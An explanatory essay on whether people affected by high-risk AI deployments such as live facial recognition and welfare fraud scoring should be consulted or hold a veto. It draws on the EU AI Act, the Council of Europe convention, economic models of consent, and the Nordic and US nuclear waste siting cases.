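# Veto or consultation: public consent in decisions on high-risk AI deployments

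## Being consulted and being able to refuse: the terms and the current AI rules

Public consent to AI deployments concerns how much say people have over AI systems that others decide to use on or near them. Police forces use AI to recognise faces, welfare offices to flag fraud, and employers to sort job applicants. The affected public means the people whose rights, livelihood, safety or surroundings such a deployment changes, whether or not they use the system themselves. The deployer is the company or public body that puts the system into use. Most existing rules give the affected public consultation at best, which means the deployer must hear people before deciding but still makes the decision. A veto is a legal power to stop the deployment by refusing it. The difference matters most for high-risk AI, where errors or misuse can seriously harm people. The EU AI Act of 2024 has its own legal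 definition of "high-risk".

### Where a deployment can stop

Suppose a city wants to use live facial recognition, in which cameras scan the face of everyone who walks past and compare it, within seconds, with a watchlist of people the police are looking for. Such scanning already happens. Witnesses described face scanning in public places without people's consent to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of British MPs and peers, which reported their evidence in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026).

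The project begins when the city decides whether to build or buy such a system. At that point it has spent little more than staff time, and the alternatives (more officers, ordinary cameras, doing nothing) are all still open. The contract comes next and settles matters that are hard to reopen later, such as who holds the data, how long the deal runs and what the city pays if it leaves early. A pilot on a few streets then provides the first local evidence about errors, and officers get used to the system during it. Full use follows, and when the contract runs out some years later, the city has to decide whether to renew it.

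The value of a power to refuse differs at each of these points. Before the purchase, people can refuse easily, but they know almost nothing about how the system will perform on their streets. After the pilot they know more, but the city now has money and its reputation at stake. Stopping a system in full use means taking away something the police rely on. Renewal is probably the most neglected opportunity of the five, since the city has to decide again anyway and could let the system lapse unless somebody approves it.

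A rule that grants the power at only one point is easy to get around. If residents can refuse only "full deployment", the city can run a pilot for three years. A software update can also add a new capability, such as searching old footage for a face, without any of the five events taking place.

Individual consent is of little help here. Consent means explicit agreement by people who were free to refuse, but a passer-by who objects to the cameras can only take another street. People can refuse the system itself only collectively.

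### From information to veto

An affected public's powers over a deployment can range from very weak to decisive. The table classifies these powers by what the deployer must do and what happens when people object.

| Power of the affected public | What the deployer must do | What follows if people object |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell people that the system exists and what it does | Nothing, in law |
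| A hearing | Take people's views before deciding | The deployer may go ahead without answering |
| A reasoned reply | Publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting those views | The deployer may go ahead once it has answered |
| Suspension | Wait until it has completed a required step, such as consultation | The project halts, and resumes when the step is complete |
| Veto subject to override | Get agreement, or get another body to set the refusal aside | The project stops unless a court, parliament or other named body lets it go ahead |
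| Outright veto | Get agreement | The project stops |

A right to a reasoned reply is stronger than it looks because a court can examine the written reasons. A suspensive right (the fourth row) only delays a deployment, though it is easy to mistake for a veto. The delay can end a project whose funding expires, but a deployer with enough time and money to keep holding meetings can eventually proceed.

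When residents' refusal can be overridden, their power depends mostly on who can override it and on what grounds. They have something close to a hearing if the council that wants the cameras can set aside their refusal by an ordinary vote, but something close to an outright veto if only a court can do so, and only when the refusal was unlawful. Anyone judging an existing procedure should therefore check who can undo a refusal, even if the procedure is called a veto.

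Legal powers to refuse exist, mostly outside AI regulation. Under the standard of free, prior and informed consent (FPIC), Indigenous peoples may give or withhold agreement to measures affecting them. Some countries also give employee representatives consent rights over technology that monitors staff.

### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known ranking of public participation, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), is much older than any AI law. It sorts participation into eight rungs by how much power citizens have over the result. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities, a US federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods, and drew on what she had seen there and in two other federal programmes.

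The bottom two rungs of Arnstein's ladder are manipulation and therapy, which she counted as non-participation. In manipulation, officials put residents on committees to engineer their support. In therapy, they treat the residents as the problem. For example, one father complained to a local agency after a hospital doctor sent his sick baby home and the baby died, and the agency's board invited him to child-care sessions. The next three rungs are informing, consultation and placation. Arnstein called these tokenism because people can hear and speak, but officials keep the right to decide. The top three rungs are partnership, delegated power and citizen control. In partnership, citizens negotiate terms that officials cannot change on their own. Under delegated power they hold most of the decision-making seats, and under citizen control they run the programme.

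Arnstein thought consultation was a sham when officials offered nothing else, though her own cases are a bit more favourable to it. In Denver, planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that those shops also gave credit and were often the only place to cash a welfare cheque, and the planners agreed to replace the education programme with new credit institutions. Consultation changed the plan because the planners were willing to listen, but nothing obliged them to listen the next time. Among the first seventy-five cities in the Model Cities programme, Arnstein counted about fifteen where residents gained a real share of power, and in all but one of them residents had made angry demands before the city offered it. She was an advocate and meant the ladder to provoke, so these counts are an informed insider's estimate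 rather than an audit.

For judging an AI procedure, the rungs leave out two things.

One thing Arnstein's ladder doesn't measure is who sets the agenda. Its rungs rank how much say people have over a plan, regardless of who chose it. Arnstein saw this problem herself. Surveys had repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but she pointed out that most of them had answered without knowing what else was possible, and that their lists might have changed if they had known about free prepaid health insurance. In the facial recognition city, residents could hold a majority on the committee that decides where the cameras go, which would count as delegated power, without ever being asked whether the city should have the cameras.

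The other omission is what happens after a refusal, although Arnstein's article does discuss vetoes. In Philadelphia, a residents' federation called the Area Wide Council held five of the eleven seats on the policy committee, and the city's agency could not send a plan to the city council until it had settled any differences with the residents. Federal law then gave the city council a final veto. In Richmond, California, the city council had also agreed to a citizens' "counter-veto", but its terms were ambiguous and untested. These three arrangements resolve a deadlock differently, and a reader cannot tell from the rung alone which one applies. Arnstein placed Philadelphia on the sixth rung, partnership, but that doesn't establish whether an outright refusal by residents would have held, which is what matters when a deployer is determined to go ahead.

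### What the EU AI Act gives affected people

No general right to refuse a high-risk deployment exists in the EU AI Act. The part of it that comes closest to public participation is the fundamental rights impact assessment, which certain deployers must carry out before they first use a high-risk system. The duty falls on public bodies, on private companies that provide public services, and on some others such as banks and insurers. The amended text, in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 27 AI Act Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, has the deployer describe:

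- how, how often and for how long it will use the system;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them;
- how humans will oversee it;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain.

The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The deployer must name the affected groups and describe the harm they may suffer, but Article 27 does not require it to speak to any of them or to wait for the regulator's approval. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider (the company that supplies the system), so a city could use its provider's assessment for part of its own.

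The European Commission's *Recital 96*, in the Act's preamble, states that deployers "could involve" representatives of the groups likely to be affected, independent experts and civil society organisations, where appropriate, to collect information. A recital explains a law but does not by itself create duties, and the word "could" makes this involvement optional in any case.

Several bodies want more than this. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, calls stakeholder engagement essential to these assessments, and *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) treats deliberation with affected groups as a condition of a meaningful assessment. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many of those who develop, sell and use AI in high-risk areas do not know how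 to assess risks to fundamental rights systematically. This supports the case for engagement, since deployers who lack that knowledge could learn a lot from the people at risk. Still, mandatory consultation would only move Article 27 to the second row of the table, and the deployer would still make the decision.

Under Article 26(7) of the EU AI Act, an employer must inform affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system in the workplace. The EU amended the Act in 2026 but did not change this duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, shows changes to Articles 25 and 27 but none to Article 26.

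Those amendments did change the timetable. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the only uses that Article 27 covers, apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in certain products that already fall under EU safety law, such as toys and medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators said they delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already in use before these dates fall under the duties only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A welfare office that switches on a risk-scoring system in autumn 2027 may therefore have until summer 2030 to comply, so an assessment meant to be done before first use could come almost three years after it.

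The Act treats live facial recognition as a special case. Article 5 prohibits the police from identifying people in public spaces in real time, except for a few listed purposes. Even for those, they normally need prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority, which can refuse. The people in those spaces have no such power.

Other parts of the Act do require individual consent. Since 2 December 2026 it has prohibited the use of AI to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Testing high-risk systems on people in real-world conditions also requires their informed consent, with an exception for law enforcement. These rules let a person refuse to be part of one use of AI, but they don't let a neighbourhood, a workforce or a group of benefit claimants stop a deployer from using a system on them.

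### The Council of Europe convention and the British proposals

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, has written its first treaty devoted to AI. Article 19 of the *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) requires each state to "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI systems are, "as appropriate", duly considered through public discussion and consultation with many stakeholders. A state could comply with that wording by doing very little. The article also concerns questions about AI in general, so a state could satisfy it with a national debate and never consult the people near a particular deployment.

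Other articles of the draft apply more directly to individual systems. Under Article 16, measures to manage risk should take account of the perspectives of people whose rights may be affected, "where appropriate". Each state must also assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban, so the power to refuse lies with the state. Article 14 is more useful in practice to someone who objects. It requires states to ensure that affected people can get enough information to contest decisions made with an AI system and, where relevant and appropriate, the use of the system itself. Contesting a use means asking a court or regulator to end it, usually after it has begun and on legal grounds, so people who simply don't want the system would have no case.

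As of October 2026, the treaty did not yet bind anyone. The Council of Europe (2024) opened it for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them by Council of Europe members (Stoyanova, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU ratified it in May 2026 and was still the only one to have done so in the October copy of *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Treaty Database, a Dutch government register. Twenty others, including the United Kingdom and the United States, had signed but not ratified.

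In Britain, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI Bill in its report of 14 September 2026, and said the Bill should give full effect to the convention (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). The committee found that regulators currently lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those that pose unacceptable risks. It also found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them, so even the demand in the weakest row of the table is unmet.

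The UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's summary of its main proposals, calls for prior approval of systems that pose a high risk to human rights. Where a system can significantly affect people, its use would have to be disclosed, along with how it is used. A single independent regulator could impose sanctions. The public's role would be to respond to a consultation on which uses to ban outright.

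Under this recommendation, the city in the facial recognition example could no longer deploy the system on its own authority. The public would have had its say earlier, on the more general question of what belongs on the national list of prohibited uses. If live facial recognition stayed off that list, residents who opposed it would depend on a regulator to refuse approval, since nothing in the summary gives them the power to refuse it themselves. The government had two months to respond to the recommendation.

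### What happens in practice

Deployers may give people more power than the law requires. According to *To be truly participative*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, every major AI laboratory now runs some form of public consultation. The essay also describes a review of 80 participatory AI initiatives, the vast majority of which consulted particular communities on narrow details of implementation and gave them no real power to decide. It does not identify the review, which is probably the 2023 survey of participatory AI design by Fernando Delgado and colleagues.

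*Position* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) later reached a similar judgement. It applied Arnstein's ladder to AI and, drawing on research from 2024, placed users at informing or consultation "at best". The finding is second-hand, and the paper argues for a "Right to AI", a case that is stronger if current participation looks poor. I still expect the finding to be broadly right, because deployers give up a lot by sharing binding power and no law covered above requires them to share it.

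The finding about narrow details is another example of the agenda gap, since people get a say over how a system works after someone else has decided that there will be one.

The other weakness is timing. According to *To be truly participative*, participation is concentrated in design, data collection and model development, and declines at deployment and monitoring. Even highly participatory projects often end once the system launches, and control returns to whoever built or commissioned it. In the example of the facial recognition city, residents would help plan the pilot but have no part in the renewal. The essay also states that the EU AI Act requires stakeholder involvement, but the Article 27 assessment does not require it, even though that is where a deployer's decision most needs it.

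In Malawi, a team from New York University and local partners is building a voice-based system for reporting crises, and plans for community councils to oversee data practices, model updates and the decision to deploy. This would give people a role in the late stages, when most projects no longer involve them. The essay describes the work as an early experiment and acknowledges that travel, translation and payment for participants cost more than a typical AI development budget allows.

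## When a veto is justified: the arguments and a worked calculation

Giving the affected public a veto takes a decision away from the deployer, so it needs a justification. Most of the reasoning comes from two American works of the 1960s and 1970s, neither about AI. One compares acquiring something with the owner's consent to taking it without consent and paying compensation. The other compares what people lose when others outvote them with the time and effort needed to get everyone to agree.

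### Agreement or compensation

When two people's interests conflict, the law has to decide whose prevails. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) call what the winner gets an entitlement and ask how strongly the law should protect it. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder has a veto. Under a liability rule, someone can take it without the holder's agreement by paying a price set by a court or another public body. The law also makes some entitlements inalienable, so the holder can't sell them. The same house can fall under all three rules. A neighbour has to persuade the owner to sell, the government can force a sale at the assessed value, and nobody can buy the house from an owner who is too drunk to understand the contract.

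A veto over an AI deployment works like a property rule. If the deployer could go ahead after paying assessed compensation, that would be a liability rule. A flat ban on some use of AI resembles inalienability, because the people it protects cannot waive it. Under consultation, the deployer holds the entitlement.

Calabresi and Melamed use an imaginary tract of land called Guidacres to explain why the law sometimes lets people take something without the owner's agreement. The tract is divided equally among 1,000 owners, who each value their parcel at $8,000, so the land is worth $8 million to them. The 100,000 residents of a neighbouring town would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million, to have a park there. The park is worth $2 million more than what the owners would give up, but the sale may well fail. Each owner has a reason to ask for part of that $2 million, and if enough of them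 ask for too much, the total passes $10 million. A veto holder who withholds agreement to extract more than its loss is called a holdout. The residents can also prevent the sale by pretending not to want the park so that others pay for it. A forced sale at an assessed price, with a tax on the residents, gets the park built.

Assessed prices have a different problem, which is that they underpay people with unusual attachments to their property. An owner who asks for $12,000 when the neighbours sold for $10,000 may be holding out for more money or may love the place. An assessor can't tell which, so compensation follows the "objective" value. This is a serious weakness for AI. An assessor can use sale prices to value land, but would have to guess how much to compensate people for losing the freedom to walk down a street unrecognised, because that freedom has no market price.

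Scholars still disagree about which rule is more efficient. According to *Optional Law in Property*, many later articles reject even the claim that property rules work better where bargaining is easy. The argument for AI deployments needs only a modest claim, that requiring agreement makes most sense when a loss is hard to price and only a few parties have to agree. Surveillance of a whole city causes losses that are hard to price, but far too many people would have to agree unless the residents have some way of deciding together.

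### How many people have to agree

A group that decides together needs a rule for how much of the group must agree. Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, consider one person choosing a voting rule before knowing what the later votes will be about. This person faces two kinds of loss. Other people may make decisions that harm them, a loss that shrinks as the rule requires more agreement and disappears under unanimity, because they can then veto any decision. Reaching agreement also takes time and bargaining, and this loss grows as more people have to agree. The best rule is the one with the lowest total loss.

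Buchanan and Tullock drew these costs as curves and didn't commit to a formula. A simple one that behaves roughly as they describe uses *p* for the share of the group whose agreement the rule requires. The cost of losing votes is *a*(1 − *p*), where *a* measures how badly other people's decisions could hurt. The cost of deciding is *bp*², where *b* is the cost of getting everyone to agree. The total is then

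*a*(1 − *p*) + *bp*²

Raising *p* slightly lowers the total by *a* per unit and raises it by 2*bp* per unit. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at *p* = *a*/(2*b*). If *a* is larger than 2*b*, the formula gives more than 100%, so unanimity is the best available rule. The table sets *b* at 100 and compares three levels of possible harm.

| Possible harm (*a*) | Best share (*p*) | Total cost at 50% | Total cost at 80% | Total cost at 100% |
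|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50%, in practice a simple majority | 75 | 84 | 100 |
| 160 | 80% | 105 | 96 | 100 |
| 200 | 100%, unanimity | 125 | 104 | 100 |

Doubling the possible harm moves the best rule from a simple majority to unanimity. The exact percentages are only illustrative, though, because they depend on the shape of the curve. Buchanan and Tullock expected the cost of deciding to rise dramatically close to unanimity, and *bp*² rises gently. With *bp*⁴, which stays low for longer and then rises fast, the best shares for the same three levels of harm are about 63%, 74% and 79%, and unanimity becomes best only when *a* reaches 400. Under both curves, worse harm justifies a more demanding rule, and 51% is, as Buchanan and Tullock remark, just one possible threshold among many.

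Requiring slightly less than unanimity can make agreement much easier to reach. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, Buchanan and Tullock describe American towns where any 20% of nearby property owners could block an exception to the zoning rules, so a builder needed the consent of 80%. If every owner had to agree, a stubborn one could demand the builder's entire profit. Under the 80% rule, that owner would risk getting nothing while the others settled.

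However, high thresholds do little to protect a small group inside a large electorate. Suppose a city wants to put cameras in a district with 5% of its voters and requires 80% approval in a citywide vote. The other 95% can approve the cameras even if everyone in the district objects. The district could stop them on its own only if the threshold exceeded 95%, and at that level almost any group of the same size could block almost any proposal. A separate vote in the district would protect its residents with far less obstruction. Buchanan and Tullock favour small deciding units for a related reason. A majority of 100 people is 51 and a majority of 1,000 is 501, so agreement is easier to reach in the smaller unit. They would enlarge the unit only as far as the effects on outsiders require.

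### What a veto does to the bargain

Suppose a deployer gains 10 from a system, in any unit of money, and a group of residents loses 4. The deployer could redesign the system, perhaps to delete footage of people who are not on a watchlist. The redesign would cost the deployer 2 and cut the residents' loss to 1.

Under consultation, the residents explain all of this and the deployer listens. If it cares only about its own gain, it keeps the original design, since the redesign would leave it with 8 instead of 10. Under a veto, it needs the residents' agreement. For the original design it must pay them at least 4, which leaves it with 6 at most. For the redesigned system it must pay them at least 1, which leaves it with 7 at most. It therefore redesigns, without a regulator having to order the redesign or even know that it was possible.

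| Rule | Design | Deployer ends with | Residents end with | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Original | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Veto, lowest possible payment (1) | Redesigned | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Veto, equal split of the gains (payment of 4.5) | Redesigned | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 |
| Compensation at the true loss | Redesigned | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Compensation at half the true loss | Original | 8 | −2 | 6 |

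A shorter contract, an outside audit or a limit on who sees the data could replace the cash payment, as long as the residents value it enough.

A veto changes the design mainly where the affected public is numerous or poor, as are most people affected by welfare and policing systems. In principle, the residents could get the redesign without a veto by paying for it. It saves them 3 and costs the deployer 2, so they could pay the deployer 2.5 and both sides would gain. Calabresi and Melamed accept that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach an efficient result whoever held the entitlement at the start, although the holder would be richer. In practice, the residents would have to collect the money from thousands of neighbours, each of whom could leave it to the others, and people on benefits may have none to give.

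Compulsory compensation is a better rival to the veto. In the fourth row it produces the same redesign without the risk of a holdout. But it needs an assessor who gets the losses roughly right. In this example, the deployer goes back to the original design if the assessor puts the losses at less than two-thirds of their true size.

Vetoes can also fail, for example when several groups each hold one. After the redesign, the deployer gains 8 and the residents lose 1, which leaves a surplus of 7 to share. Suppose five separate residents' associations each hold a veto, and each demands a gain of 2 on top of its own losses. Any one of these demands fits within the surplus, but together they come to 10. The deployer withdraws and no one gains anything, when the associations could have had up to 1.4 each. Giving a single veto to a body that speaks for all five removes this problem. Requiring four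 of the five to agree might also help. Four demands of 2 would still come to more than 7, but an association that insisted on 2 would risk the deployer reaching a deal with the other four instead.

A single veto holder can also block a good project by mistake. If residents believe a rumour that they will lose 9 even under the redesigned system, they won't accept less than 9. The deployer can't pay more than 8, so a project worth 7 is blocked. Deployers make the opposite mistake. If residents would really lose 12 under the original system but the deployer believes they would lose 4, the system goes ahead under consultation and the two sides together end up 2 worse off. Both rules are vulnerable to bad estimates, so a designer should consider who is more likely to estimate the loss correctly and how easily a wrong decision can be undone. Money for independent advice helps people estimate the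 loss, and a date for reconsidering each refusal makes a wrong one easier to undo.

### The criteria for a veto

The formula includes severity directly, as *a*. Buchanan and Tullock thought that people would insist on near-unanimity wherever a collective decision could take away their personal or property rights. Under Indigenous rights law, the duty to obtain consent similarly grows with the impact. But severity alone doesn't justify a veto. An AI system that ranks patients in an emergency department could kill someone by ranking them too low, but any resident of the city might be that patient, and refusing a good system could kill people too. An expert regulator seems better placed than voting residents to decide whether to use such a system.

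Whether harm can be undone affects when the public should be able to use its power, as well as how strong that power should be. Suppose a system brings in 10 and is equally likely to do no harm or harm of 16. Starting now is worth 2 on average (10 minus 8). Suppose also that waiting a year loses 1 but reveals whether the system is harmful. The city can then go ahead only if the system is harmless, which is worth 4 on average (5 minus 1). If the city could instead start now and switch off a harmful system after harm of only 1, starting now would be worth 4.5 (5 minus 0.5), which is better than waiting. The public therefore needs a power to refuse before first use when harm would be permanent, and a power to stop the system later, for example at renewal, when the deployer can undo the harm. The harm from AI deployments can often be only partly undone. A city can switch off its cameras but can't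 recall face data that someone has copied, and a welfare office can repay a wrongly stopped benefit but can't reverse an eviction that followed.

Averages hide harm that falls on a small group. If a system gives 100,000 residents a benefit worth 1 each and does 500 others harm worth 100 each, a cost-benefit analysis approves it by 100,000 to 50,000, and a vote would approve it by an even larger margin. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, describe the same problem in tests of language models, where a response that suits the majority can systematically fail a minority without lowering the average score much. A veto is also practical when harm is concentrated, because an identifiable group can organise and decide. But concentration justifies a veto only when the harm is real. Annoyance among the residents of one street doesn't justify letting them stop an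 automated parking system.

Being able to opt out limits the harm a person can suffer. Buchanan and Tullock argue in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that a bad local decision can harm someone no more than moving elsewhere would. That limit is high for a tenant with children at school, who may also have nowhere better to go. Consultation and an individual right to refuse may be enough for someone who dislikes a bank's AI, since they can usually change banks, but may not be enough for a benefit claimant, who has only one welfare office.

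Political voice matters because the voting theory assumes that people win some votes and lose others. Buchanan and Tullock say that their analysis has little relevance where a permanent coalition dominates, for example along racial or religious lines, since its members would never choose rules that protected the people they expect to outvote. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, add that the majority may not recognise a threat to something everyone values when only a marginalised group experiences it. Homeowners who vote in large numbers can often rely on a consultation because councillors need their support, but migrants without a vote, or a minority that loses every election, have much less to bargain with.

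If a deployer judges its own case, that is a reason to take the decision away from it, but not enough reason to give the affected public a veto. Cohen and Suzor note that companies decide which questions the public may discuss and then judge for themselves whether its recommendations are feasible. The EU AI Act's impact assessment likewise leaves the deployer to describe its own risks. An independent regulator with the power to refuse deployment would also solve this problem, so the argument for a public veto depends on the other criteria.

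The last consideration, the harm a refusal does to third parties, counts against a veto. If claimants refuse a system that catches fraud, taxpayers pay for the fraud, and if residents refuse cameras, a violent offender may go uncaught and attack someone else. Consent can also harm outsiders. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a landowner who sells to a polluter and leaves the neighbours with the damage. Similarly, a district that accepts cameras in return for a new park also subjects commuters to surveillance. Serious harm to others is a good reason to allow an override, but only by an independent body, not the deployer, and only if that body has to show how much harm the refusal would do and why no alternative would work.

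Severe harm and an identifiable affected group both look necessary for a veto, so the criteria shouldn't simply be added up. Without severe harm, a veto's drawbacks outweigh the protection it gives, and without an identifiable group, nobody can exercise it sensibly. Whether people can opt out, whether they have much political voice and whether the deployer judges its own system then determine if a milder measure would be enough. Automated fraud scoring in a welfare office meets all the conditions for a veto, and refusing it mostly costs money, so claimants have a strong case for a veto with a narrow override. A chatbot that answers questions about rubbish collection meets almost none of them, so consultation is enough. Live facial recognition is a harder case because nobody can opt out, but the people scanned are close to being the whole city, which favours a decision by the city's voters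 or council. A separate veto makes more sense for a district where the police plan to concentrate the cameras.

### Nuclear waste and the fear that a veto blocks everything

Some communities with a veto have still accepted nuclear waste, although the most common objection to a local veto is that no community would ever accept anything unpleasant. Nuclear waste is a demanding test because few people want it near them and it stays dangerous for longer than any institution has lasted. Finland and Sweden gave municipalities a veto over permanent underground stores for spent fuel, and Eurajoki in Finland and Östhammar in Sweden eventually agreed to host them. *Role of the host communities in final disposal of spent nuclear fuel* (Kari, Kojo and Lehtonen, 2021) traces what happened in both municipalities.

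Sweden and Finland both began by choosing sites on geological grounds, and in both countries communities without a formal veto stopped the work. Protests forced the Swedish nuclear waste company SKB to stop its test drilling in 1985. The Finnish power company TVO listed 102 possible areas and in 1986 announced its first site for investigation, in Ikaalinen, but local resistance and alarm over the Chernobyl accident ended the work before it had properly started.

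SKB changed its approach in 1992 and wrote to every Swedish municipality asking for volunteers. Only a few remote ones were interested, so it turned to places that already had nuclear facilities. One of them, Östhammar, bargained hard. It reviewed SKB's preliminary study with help from a university and proposed corrections. It let the site investigation begin only after SKB had added to its research, and it demanded unlimited access to the results. A nuclear waste fund paid for much of this expertise. The environment minister also promised that the government would not consider overruling a municipal refusal, which suggests that the government had the legal power to do so.

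Östhammar and the other finalist, Oskarshamn, then together announced that they would veto the repository unless the losing municipality also received compensation. In 2009 they agreed with SKB on a package worth €160–216 million, 75% of which went to the loser. Östhammar's council approved the repository in October 2020 by 38 votes to 7, with 3 abstentions (Dalton, 2020, *Municipality Approves Repository Plans, Paving Way For Gov't Go-Ahead*). In that year's local poll, 82% of respondents were in favour, according to the British government's news story *Swedish community votes 'yes' for a Geological Disposal Facility*. Construction began in January 2025, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

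Eurajoki's change of mind was more striking. The municipality wrote its opposition to a repository into its strategic plan in 1982 and repeated it for years. The Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gave the proposed host municipality a veto, and by the mid-1990s Eurajoki was cooperating with TVO. Money was a major reason. In 1999 Eurajoki asked for a higher property tax on the repository, and the government proposed one six months later. The council accepted the repository in 2000 on condition that it hold only fuel used in Finland. In October 2026 the government granted the operating licence, the first in the world for such a repository (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). Disposal can't begin until the safety regulator completes a final inspection.

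The American procedure looked similar on paper. A 1982 law let a state's governor refuse a repository that the president had chosen, and Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, did so for Yucca Mountain on 8 April 2002. In his *Statement of Reasons* (2002), Guinn argued that the project was wrong both scientifically and legally. Congress then had 90 legislative days to overturn the refusal, according to the American Institute of Physics, and the Las Vegas Sun reported that a simple majority in each chamber was enough. The House voted for the site on 8 May and the Senate on 9 July, and *Public Law 107–200* (2002) approved it on 23 July.

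Before the vote, the Institute for Local Self-Reliance pointed out that Nevada had no reactors, while the 31 states that did held 62 of the 100 Senate seats. Most of the senators who could override Nevada's refusal therefore came from states with waste to send away. In practice, Nevada had little more than a right to be heard within a set time. In Sweden, the government wanted the repository but had promised in advance to respect a refusal.

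The override did not produce a repository either. Yucca Mountain is unfinished and abandoned nearly 40 years after it was selected as the country's only site, according to Patteson's *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (2026). The Trump administration now wants to store the waste in willing states, as Northey and Camacho reported in *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (2026), and it has named five candidates. Meanwhile, more than 95,000 metric tons of waste have accumulated around the country, according to Patteson's *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (2026). The communities that store it are the third parties who bear the burden of the deadlock. Many things can stop a project over four decades, so Yucca Mountain doesn't prove that overrides fail, but it does show that removing a veto doesn't guarantee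 that the project gets built.

The Nordic cases show that a local veto doesn't block every project, but they don't show that a veto brings about agreement. Both countries have unusually high trust in public institutions, and both host communities already had nuclear plants. MKG, a Swedish environmental organisation that scrutinises the nuclear waste programme, stresses that Östhammar relied heavily on the industry's jobs and that SKB sponsored local sport and culture. The repository may have gone where people minded it least, which is what should happen when communities can trade their consent for benefits. But a town so dependent on the industry for jobs may not have been entirely free to refuse.

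Delay is another reason for caution about vetoes. Finland started screening sites for its spent-fuel repository in 1983 and issued the operating licence 43 years later. Spent fuel can wait in interim storage, but an AI system may be obsolete within a few years, so a veto with no deadline could prevent a deployment that residents would eventually have accepted.

The largest difference between a nuclear repository and many AI deployments is that the repository can go somewhere else. TVO began with 102 possible areas, and SKB could write to every municipality in Sweden, so no single refusal could end the project and no single community could demand the project's whole value. The data centres voted on in 2026 are similar, because a developer can look for another town. But a police force that wants live facial recognition in its own city can't take the project elsewhere, so a refusal ends it.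 This makes the city's veto more powerful than Eurajoki's was, and makes it more important to settle in advance who may override it.

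## Who counts as affected, and who can refuse for them

A law that lets affected people veto an AI deployment has to define who belongs to that group and how the group decides. Suppose a law lets "those affected" refuse a fraud-scoring system in a welfare office but doesn't define either. Forty claimants sign a letter against the system, two hundred others tick a box in favour on the office's website, and a charity objects on behalf of people who heard about neither the letter nor the website poll. The office can pick whichever answer suits it. The law's designers have to settle both questions before any dispute starts, because afterwards each side will argue for whichever definition of the group gives it a majority.

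### Everyone affected, or only those subject to the rule

The fraud-scoring system matters most to current claimants, but also to their children, their landlords, people who will claim next year and taxpayers. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace the idea to the law code of the Roman emperor Justinian and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he also saw that it might give the same resident a vote on schools but not on zoning, and that people who pay more tax could use it to demand a larger say. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results mattered so much to them.

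The philosopher Robert Goodin later defended something close to the friend's joke. His *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007) argued that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that could possibly affect them. Limiting the vote to people actually affected would be circular, because who is affected depends on which option wins, and that depends on who votes. Goodin therefore includes everyone whom any possible outcome could affect, which for many decisions is nearly everyone. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he accepted limits on what people may vote on, but still thought that in an ideal world the electorate could be unlimited.

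Critics object that the principle has no natural limit. Warren (2017) explains in *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* that a growing electorate weakens the ties between its members and shrinks each person's say, and that nobody could run a system in which everyone voted on everything. Being affected also doesn't always give someone a right to decide. In an example from Robert Nozick, several people want to marry someone who loves somebody else, and the choice affects them all without entitling any of them to a vote.

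Warren counts only effects on essential interests, meaning people's ability to direct their own lives and develop their abilities. A larger effect gives a stronger claim. The rejected suitors have no claim, because giving them a vote would take an essential choice away from someone else. This narrows the group a great deal, although somebody still has to judge which interests are essential. A claimant who could lose the rent money clearly qualifies and a taxpayer who might pay slightly more clearly doesn't, but the landlord's case is debatable.

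The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people whom a law or policy coerces. This group is smaller and easier to identify. A welfare office can cut off claimants' benefits, so claimants would get a say, but their landlords would not. Warren objects that the principle ignores the many effects that cross borders or come from markets. This is a large gap for AI, because an employer that screens applications with software has no legal authority over the applicants, and a data centre has none over the neighbours who hear its fans. Both groups would have a say only as voters on the laws that permit these activities.

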